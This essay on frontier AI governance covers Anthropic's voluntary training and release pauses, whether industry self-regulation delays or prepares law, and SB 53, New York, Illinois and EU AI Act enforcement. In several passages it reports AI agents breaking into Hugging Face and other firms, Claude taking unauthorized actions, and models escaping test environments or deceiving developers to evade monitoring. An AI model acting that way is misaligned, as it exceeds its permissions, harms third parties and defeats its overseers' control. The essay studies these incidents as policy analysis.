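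Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. It had found that its classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need, and the pause would last until they improved. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives no end date for the pause. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wrote that the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

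The six weeks in Johnson's headline refer to a separate decision about training. Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

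Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This wait is a trial of a much longer one that Amodei wants the law to require. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

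Amodei called these steps "voluntary and unilateral". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not require the training delay. Anthropic had given up its general commitment to pause, and its promise to wait when it was ahead applied only if no competitor would soon have a comparable model. Amodei thought American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart. The release pause is closer to what the policy requires, since Anthropic must keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built. But Amodei's complaint was that more capable models need better classifiers, which goes beyond that minimum.

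In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, arguing that no company could keep such a promise alone. Nine months later it paused two activities, apparently without any obligation to do so. The simplest version of its argument, that a company cannot pause alone, is therefore false for a delay of this size, though a longer pause would be a much harder test.

The delay was also only partial, because smaller-scale research continued. Amodei expected this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). A pause in releases costs a company sales, but it needn't slow research. In August Anthropic had a stronger model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release and that its staff used heavily for coding and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no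 plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping such a model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the model can still speed up work on its successor.

Still, the lost progress probably mattered. If METR is right that Anthropic's models have been improving twice as fast as before, six weeks of lost progress would equal about twelve weeks at the old pace.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to Ortutay. The rise might suggest that holding back alone is worth more than the argument assumes, but one day's price can't separate the effect of the delay from other causes. The shares had been trading for only eleven days, and Nolan reports that unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

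Anthropic was also probably not the only company holding back. OpenAI had kept its largest training run on hold until late August, paused its most advanced training again in September, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. By 1 September, both companies were slowing some releases and pausing some training, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that "neither is stopping". In the example's terms, both may have been holding back a little, partly because each could see the other doing so. That would fit the conditional promise better than the lone one, even though neither company had signed anything.

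Without better checks, outsiders can't be sure how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one generation of models and started using its computers for the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic could probably settle the question if the company let them publish what they saw.

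A pause also works better as a signal when the reason for it is specific. In the online discussion *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one participant said an earlier decision to withhold Claude Mythos rested on specific and easily understood concerns, and doubted the value of a pause based on vague ones. By that measure, the release pause is a better signal than the training delay. Outsiders could judge whether the classifiers had reached the required standard, provided Anthropic published it. They will have little to check in January for the training delay, because the reason given for it is "a higher standard of safety".

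When Williams and Freund defended the February change, they compared three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. The November measures suggest a fourth option, promising a delay of limited length whatever competitors do. A company can estimate what it would lose by waiting two weeks or two months, and outsiders can count the days. The promise wouldn't guarantee that the safeguards were ready when the delay ended, but a company would find it much harder to excuse breaking it than breaking a promise to wait until the risk is acceptable.

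### Risk that no single company controls

Even if every developer kept every promise in its framework, including any promise to pause, the total risk could still be too high, because each framework limits only one company's contribution to it. In 2024, Titus compared this structural risk to climate change.

Risks that each developer considers acceptable can add up to more than the public would accept. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1% chance per year that their models cause a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A public that would tolerate 1% from the whole industry faces almost ten times that, even though no company has exceeded its own limit. Nobody can do this calculation with real figures, because most companies state no measurable risk tolerance.

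Judging each model only by the risk it adds makes the problem worse. If each new model is allowed to raise the existing risk by a tenth, eight releases in a row can more than double it, and each company can truthfully say that its own model added little. This is one reason it is useful to require Anthropic to report absolute risk as well. But a report can only show that the total is too high, and Anthropic can reduce only its own share.

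Some dangers can't be divided among individual companies. Anthropic wants safeguards around automated research partly because very fast progress could upset the global balance of power. That risk depends on how fast the whole field moves, but Anthropic's threshold measures the company's own progress. Five companies could each stay just below such a threshold while governments struggled to keep up with their combined progress. Competitive pressure is also a structural risk, because it can push every company to lower its standards even if none of them wants to.

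The climate comparison is imperfect. A single frontier model might cause a catastrophe, while one factory's emissions barely affect the sea, so one AI developer's good conduct matters far more than one factory's. Frontier developers should also find it easier to agree on a shared limit because there are only a handful of them, although antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. But a factory that closes removes its own emissions, whereas a developer that stops may remove very little risk if Anthropic's argument is right, because rivals take over its customers and competitive position.

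## Whether self-regulation delays or prepares law

AI governance researchers disagree about whether preparedness frameworks make a law covering every developer more or less likely. Such a law could limit the total risk from all developers, which separate voluntary commitments cannot do.

The delay claim is that binding rules arrive later or weaker because frameworks reassure lawmakers, and the voters and campaigners who press them to act, that someone is already dealing with the problem. Titus warned in the Federation of American Scientists paper that policymakers might rely too heavily on self-regulation.

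According to the preparation claim, companies find out which practices are workable and name them, and lawmakers then adopt the practices and their names, so rules arrive sooner or are better designed. Wildeford writes that a company usually starts with an internal policy, governments then build joint pledges on such policies, and the practices that prove workable spread through the industry. If too few companies follow them, lawmakers require them.

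If self-regulation delays law, we would expect support for regulation to fall after companies make commitments, and opponents of a bill to cite what companies already do. If it prepares the way for law, we would expect the bill's supporters to cite those practices, and the text of new laws to resemble earlier frameworks.

Self-regulation can prepare the way for some laws while delaying others. Because frameworks already exist, a legislature might quickly require every developer to publish one but see no urgent need to require a licence for training dangerous models. Frameworks can also have both effects on a single bill, if they help it pass but also help its opponents remove the strictest parts.

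### Why firms restrain themselves

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the standard economic account of the claim that self-regulation delays law. Citizens who want a law have to organise, inform themselves and lobby, which takes time and money. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by giving citizens part of what they want in advance.

Suppose a law would be worth 15 to citizens and a campaign to pass it would cost them 10, leaving a net gain of 5. If firms voluntarily make a change worth 6, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost. Citizens then don't campaign and the law doesn't pass, but they end up with 6 instead of 5. To prevent a campaign, firms always have to offer at least what citizens would have gained from it after costs, so in this simple case a delayed law does the public no harm.

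That conclusion depends on the firms keeping their promise. If a campaign is harder to start a second time, because its staff have found other jobs and the public has lost interest, firms can take back some of the 6. It also depends on citizens judging correctly what the promise is worth, which is difficult when a company's framework commits it only to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. So firms seem to respond to the prospect of law, but this doesn't show that their cuts prevented any particular law.

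In a later model by Egorov and Harstad, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), activists can also boycott firms. The possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs in this model but leads to delays.

A weak voluntary scheme may also result from political opposition to regulation. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled governments that turn to voluntary agreements because opposition has already made environmental taxes impossible. Anyone who saw only a voluntary agreement and no tax might wrongly conclude that the agreement had blocked the tax. The same mistake is easy to make about AI in the United States, where proposals for strict rules would have had powerful opponents even if no company had written a framework.

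### Whether promises reduce support for regulation

Experiments can get around this problem, because researchers decide at random who hears about a promise. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran such experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants said how much they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, before and after considering a milder step that companies might take voluntarily. In some versions companies promised 70% recycled content and in others only 30%, with either half or all of the industry taking part.

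Modest promises reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the number of companies involved mattered more than how much they promised. In simulations by Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without self-regulation, 16% when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4% when it made a demanding one.

If this holds for AI, the Seoul pledge was close to the least demanding way for companies to hold off regulation. It covered most of the leading developers, and the frameworks that followed scored a median of 18% in the SaferAI study.

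A larger test found much weaker effects. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) used real company pledges and proposed laws in two studies with more than 2,800 Americans. Reading about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart were more inclined to think the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support for a law, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support. Kim and colleagues then repeated the earlier experiment with a promise by the whole industry. They found no effect in the full sample, though support fell by less than 2 points among participants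 who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information.

Frameworks therefore probably have little effect on public opinion. They may still influence officials and campaigners, whom Malhotra and colleagues tested but Kim and colleagues did not. Although the evidence on this group is the thinnest, the claim that frameworks delay law is most plausible here, because the people who draft AI bills know the frameworks well and few voters have read one.

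Companies may not keep the promises they make under threat of law. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep a commitment to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of compliance were the least likely to keep their commitments. Close inspection thus seems to work better than extracting a promise under threat, and neither does much for the firms that most need to improve.

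### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies started Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association, with about 180 member firms, made participation a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices. They had to work on reducing pollution, but not by any set amount, and each firm assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

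King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the industry's self-regulation programme. Members improved no faster than other firms. In some models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms.

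Firms chose whether to join, so members might have done worse because cleaning up was harder for them. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking at each firm's other plants. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, gives a company more reason to join the programme but doesn't directly affect its plant in Louisiana, so they could use conditions at the first plant to help isolate the effect of membership on the second. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership did not reduce pollution relative to the number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%, more than the average plant's improvement in a year.

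The two studies used different methods, and neither found a benefit. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period King and Lenox studied, but Lenox attributed the long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied that it had since replaced the codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. Neither study covers the period after those changes.

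King and Lenox suggest that a common code can act as a "smoke screen". If each firm responded to public pressure in its own way, outsiders could tell the serious firms from the rest, but a common code makes all its members look alike. Something similar could happen with AI when a company gets credit just for having a framework.

### Nuclear operators

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* points out that the utilities incorporated INPO before the president's commission on the accident had published its final report. One would expect this timing from an industry trying to act before regulators did.

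INPO inspects and rates plants. Utility chief executives dominate its board and its reports are confidential, but it has power over its members. A plant's rating affects its insurance, and pressure from INPO can lead to executives losing their jobs or a plant shutting down, according to slides published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. The slides also report that a typical plant in the 1980s ran at 63% of its capacity and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. Thirty years after INPO's founding, the figures were 91% and zero. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* adds that radiation doses and industrial accident rates both fell by a factor of seven.

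These impressive figures come from INPO and people close to it, and they only compare the industry before and after INPO. Researchers could compare Responsible Care's members with non-members. But all nuclear operators joined INPO, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

Many observers think the commission was essential to INPO's success. King and Lenox, drawing on work by Joseph Rees, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown its assessment of a member to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Regulation also limited competition between utilities, so an operator had less to lose by being careful.

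After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission reasoned that oil companies, like nuclear operators, share a reputation that depends on the worst of them and cannot operate without government permission. The industries also differed in that only 26 utilities owned all the American reactors. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that any new body would supplement strong federal regulation.

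### Aviation

Aviation is Wildeford's main example of voluntary practice turning into law, but federal law also came early there. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. Aviation companies had lobbied for the Act because they doubted that people would fly without it.

Later voluntary schemes worked inside that legal system. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration formed a joint team to study accident data and agree on voluntary improvements. The agency credits the team with helping to reduce the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Like INPO's figures, this is only a before-and-after comparison. Aviation therefore supports the claim that self-regulation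 prepares the way for law, but mostly where regulators could already ground an aircraft.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | US aviation | Frontier AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone outside the company stop unsafe operation? | Not under the codes | Yes, the nuclear regulator | Yes, the aviation regulator | Not under the frameworks |
| Can outsiders see the results? | Yes, through public emissions data | The regulator can | Yes, through accident investigations | Mostly only with the company's help |
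| Do members compete on speed or price? | Yes | Little | Yes, on price | Yes, on both |
| How many firms matter? | About 180 | About 26 | Dozens | A handful |

Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few firms, and they share a reputation. OpenAI's competitors also faced questions after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On enforcement and outside checks, frameworks look more like Responsible Care in its early years. AI developers were in some ways in a worse position, since outsiders could at least look up what a chemical plant had released. AI companies also have much less time than airlines did, as Wildeford notes that aviation had decades to develop its standards.

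### The debate over SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious attempt by an American state to regulate catastrophic risks from frontier AI. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, when only a few companies had frameworks. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon.

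The best-known objections to the bill differed from the one that the delay claim predicts, which is that companies were already doing enough. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affected national security and competitiveness. Other critics feared that the bill would harm open-weight models, whose developers can't control what people do with them after release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote in his veto message that the state needed safety protocols with enforceable consequences, which suggests that he didn't think voluntary commitments were enough.

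The bill's supporters cited the voluntary commitments to argue for it. Wiener replied to OpenAI that the bill would make large developers test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already promised to do. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's protocols resembled the frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He thought a law would improve on them because some companies still had no framework and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. He concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

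Anthropic had also helped to weaken the bill. In July it asked legislators to drop most penalties for companies that had not yet caused harm, and to let each company design its own protocol. Wiener accepted much of this. Anthropic, which had the oldest framework, therefore made the bill both milder and easier to defend. This is consistent with self-regulation partly delaying law and partly preparing for it.

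Governments and companies have also proposed voluntary arrangements as a substitute for law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of large general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, instead of the binding duties the EU was considering for its AI Act. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as meeting the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

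Neither proposal stopped legislation. EU negotiators agreed on binding duties within weeks, and Newsom signed SB 53 the next month. The record overrepresents such failures, though, because a legislator who feels reassured and never introduces a bill leaves no documents. The veto of SB 1047 is the most important delay on record, but Newsom gave other reasons for it.

### What the laws took from the frameworks

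The text of the laws gives more support to the claim that self-regulation prepares the way for legislation. SB 53 requires large developers to produce a document describing the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they apply as a result, how they protect unreleased model weights, and how they will keep the document up to date. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 covered all four. When Anthropic endorsed the bill two years later, it said the requirements would formalise what it and other frontier developers already did.

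New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The central document in the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a Safety and Security Framework, in which developers define tiers of risk largely by what a model can do.

The laws' resemblance to company frameworks doesn't prove that companies were the original source. METR and other outside experts advised companies and governments alike, and the Seoul pledge gave both a common list of topics. But the claim that self-regulation prepares law requires only that the practices existed before the laws, and they did. The first American law to require a framework came about two years after the first framework.

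Frameworks may also have influenced what the legislators left out. SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases and required outside audits. SB 53, which passed a year later, does neither and mainly requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. One explanation, in line with the delay claim, is that frameworks had made a mild law look sufficient. Another, based on Lyon's argument, is that Wiener wrote a bill that could survive the same opponents who had defeated the stricter one. The veto makes Lyon's explanation more convincing, because the stricter provisions had failed before the milder bill was proposed.

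### Whose idea of risk becomes law

A law based on company frameworks may also preserve the companies' own idea of what counts as a risk. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. In their model, two firms compete on quality and a regulator plans to set a minimum standard. If the better firm can commit to a quality level first, the regulator sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and society is worse off. A leading company that sincerely exceeds current standards can therefore still weaken future ones. Lutz and colleagues warn in particular about long gaps between deciding to regulate and issuing the detailed rules. The EU left such a gap when it passed the AI Act in 2024 and had the code of practice drafted afterwards, with AI companies taking part in the discussions.

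California's law shows some of this influence. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a short list of dangers that closely follows the frameworks: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. The definition also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes most structural risks.

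But legislators and regulators have departed from the companies' frameworks, and they can evidently add dangers that companies leave out when they want to. SB 53 applies to much smaller disasters than OpenAI's voluntary framework does. The EU's code covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped the similar risk of persuasion three months before the code came out.

The burden of proof may be harder to change. Under most frameworks, a company may keep building and releasing models unless its tests show that a threshold is near. A drug company, by contrast, may not sell a medicine until it has shown a regulator that the medicine is safe and effective. SB 53 adopted the AI companies' approach, and amendments that add a risk or raise a fine don't change it. The burden of proof matters when tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found with biology, because the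 outcome then depends on which side the law requires to produce the evidence.

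## What binding law adds to voluntary frameworks

Lawmakers who borrow from company frameworks can still change who may rewrite the rules, who checks compliance, and the penalties for a breach. Two such laws are in force as of early December 2026: California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to register from the same day but doesn't require a framework or an audit until 2028.

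| | Voluntary framework | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The company | The company, on ten topics the law lists | As in California | As in California | The law sets a duty to reduce risk, and the company writes a framework to meet it |
| Who may change them? | The company | The company, if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days | As in California | As in California | The company can change its framework but not the duty |
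| Who checks? | The company, and outsiders it invites | The attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | The state emergency agency, the attorney general and a yearly outside auditor | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | As in New York | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or removal of the model from the market |
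| Whom do they cover? | The company | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Providers of the most advanced models on the EU market |

All three states define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's threshold for its stricter duties is ten times lower, at 10^25 (DLA Piper, 2025). The states also apply a revenue test, so a well-funded start-up that had sold little could train a model as capable as any without needing a framework. It would only have to report serious incidents and publish a short notice with facts such as the model's release date and intended uses.

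### Frameworks that companies write and states enforce

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must then do what it has written. Davis Polk, a law firm, stresses that this makes SB 53 more than a disclosure law, because a company can be sued for abandoning any practice it publishes.

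This hybrid spares legislators from deciding which score on a virology test is dangerous, but it also means they don't decide how safe a model has to be. A company could cover all ten topics and still set its thresholds so high that no model ever reached them. A company with strict thresholds would run a greater risk of breaking the law. The wording of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding, because it requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic.

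The law gives companies less freedom over when they publish safety information. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing any safety report, and it could say that its promises had set no deadline. Under SB 53, by the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Google might have argued that an "experimental" release was not a deployment. New York's definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exception would hardly fit a model that a company has opened to the public and promoted as its best.

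Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This rule covers models that the public never sees, such as the one Anthropic kept for its own staff in the summer of 2026.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. The changes listed in an analysis by the California Legislature include cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and keeping assessments of internal use confidential. Legislators also narrowed some kinds of "critical safety incident", which companies must report, to events that actually cause harm.

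The governor's officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53, and that amendment may explain why. New York's law has a similar list of incidents, which includes a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's computers without creating any duty to report it.

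The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest in checking whether companies comply. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first American law to make large AI developers hire outside auditors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid note-taking. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess whether the executives in charge have been given real power. The SaferAI study found that the median company was furthest behind its best peers in this kind of governance. But the auditor measures the company against its own framework, so a company that followed weak rules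 would get a clean report.

### The EU's duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as chemical attacks or loss of control over AI. A company can therefore follow its own framework fully and still break the law if the framework is too weak to reduce these risks.

The Code of Practice describes one way to meet this duty. Independent experts led the drafting for the Commission's AI Office, and companies, academics and campaign groups commented on successive drafts before the final version came out on 10 July 2025. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance* reports that signing is voluntary and gives companies a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's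 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the duty in some other way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. No state law lets officials take a model off the market because it is dangerous.

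The Commission has so far relied on its milder powers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) calls technical dialogue with companies the "first tool of choice". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. On 11 September, responding to the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing written replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports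 that formal investigations could open that month over AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

Those investigations would test how far the Act reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment before any customer has used them. California's SB 53, by contrast, plainly covers internal use but gives the state no power to stop it.

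The Commission also depends on companies to learn what happens inside them. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog.

### A company that weakens its framework before a release

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that crosses its biology threshold until an outside laboratory study is done. A new model crosses the threshold on 1 March, and the study would take six weeks. On 2 March the company deletes the promise, and on 3 March it releases the model.

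If the company had left the promise in its framework and skipped the study, it would have broken SB 53. Because it changed the framework first, it has probably complied. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change, which means by 1 April, four weeks after the release. The law sets no standard for the justification, and nobody has the power to reject it.

The company would still face some legal risk in March. On the day of release, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework. If it claimed to have followed the framework while the old text was still on its website, the claim could be misleading, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. The attorney general could also argue that the old promise still applied, because the law requires a company to comply with the framework it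 publishes, and the new one was not yet public. SB 53 does not settle that point. A careful company would avoid both problems by publishing the change before the release.

New York and Illinois copied the 30-day rule. New York's new office may add reporting requirements, perhaps including earlier notice of a change, but nothing in the Act suggests that it could forbid one. An Illinois auditor would compare the company's conduct with whichever version of its framework applied at the time. Only the EU could object to the substance of a change, by finding that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk and ordering it to do more. If the Commission began with dialogue as usual, the model would probably have been on sale for months before that order.

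Under SB 53, a company has to justify a modification to its framework only if it is "material", and the company makes the first judgment about what is material. Before the law was in force, Anthropic loosened its rule about insider threats eight days before activating ASL-3, and called the change minor. In February 2026, with the law in force, OpenAI said it was clarifying an ambiguous passage about GPT-5.3-Codex, and it is unclear whether a clarification counts as a modification.

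A notice period would close most of this gap. If a weaker rule took effect only 90 days after publication, a company could not weaken a rule for a model about to launch, but could still correct one that had turned out badly.

### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company considers good practice, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI makes the same split between legal and voluntary commitments.

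*California § 22757.15* (2025) allows fines against a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Each promise a company adds to that legally required framework is one more thing the state can sue over, while the same promise in a separate voluntary policy carries much less risk. Companies therefore have a strong reason to put no more than the law requires in the framework and to keep experiments, ambitious goals and anything likely to change in the voluntary policy.

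The separation has a legitimate purpose, since a company unsure whether a new safeguard will work might not announce it if failure could mean a lawsuit. But it also means that the law enforces the less ambitious document. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, SB 53 had been in force for almost two months. The promise was in the voluntary policy, so the law's duty to justify material changes probably did not apply to it, although Anthropic did explain the change publicly.

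SB 53 also applies in part to the voluntary document, because it forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their "management of catastrophic risk", wherever those statements appear. If Anthropic wrote in its voluntary policy that it was running classifiers it had switched off, the state could sue. The company would have a defence if it had made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

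### What a fine costs

A company that takes in $50 billion a year would earn back California's maximum fine of $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. It would need about half an hour to earn back the $3 million that New York and Illinois can demand for each violation after the first, and an hour and three-quarters for the $10 million that California's legislators first proposed.

In the EU, the maximum fine for that company would be 3% of its turnover, or $1.5 billion. That is about 11 days' revenue and 1,500 times the Californian maximum. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the ceiling is €15 million if that is more than 3% of turnover, so smaller companies can't treat a fine as trivial either.

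If releasing a model before its safeguards were ready would earn a company an extra $500 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. A $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the company thought the chance of having to pay was greater than one in three. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, so the real deterrent in Europe is weaker than this, but a company at least has to weigh the risk of a fine against the expected profit.

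American fines can add up, because the states count each violation separately. A company that broke a hundred promises could owe California $100 million, although that is still less than a day's revenue. In a lawsuit, the company's staff also have to hand over documents and testify, and customers read about it. These consequences may matter more than the money to a company that could previously ignore its voluntary framework and face only criticism.

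In all three states, only the attorney general, an elected official, can enforce the penalties. The New York and Illinois laws expressly deny private citizens the right to sue under them. A watchdog like the Midas Project can complain, but the case will proceed only if the attorney general's office has the time, expertise and will to pursue it.

### How ordinary law can reach a voluntary promise

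A company can face legal action over what it says about safety even without an AI law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices nationwide, and states have similar laws. California sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition law, partly over the company's public statements about its control of experimental models.

Privacy policies show how a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. American companies wrote most of them without a general federal law requiring it, and the Federal Trade Commission then treated broken privacy promises as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 and accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order, which is 5,000 times the maximum penalty under California's SB 53.

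Deception law works best against false statements about the present. A claim such as "We monitor every training run" is true or false on the day a company writes it. A promise such as "We will pause if our safeguards are inadequate" is harder to challenge, because a company that later proceeds may have changed its mind. The government would usually have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or went on advertising it after dropping it. Like SB 53, deception law can therefore be used to punish a company that secretly breaks its framework, but not one that openly weakens it.

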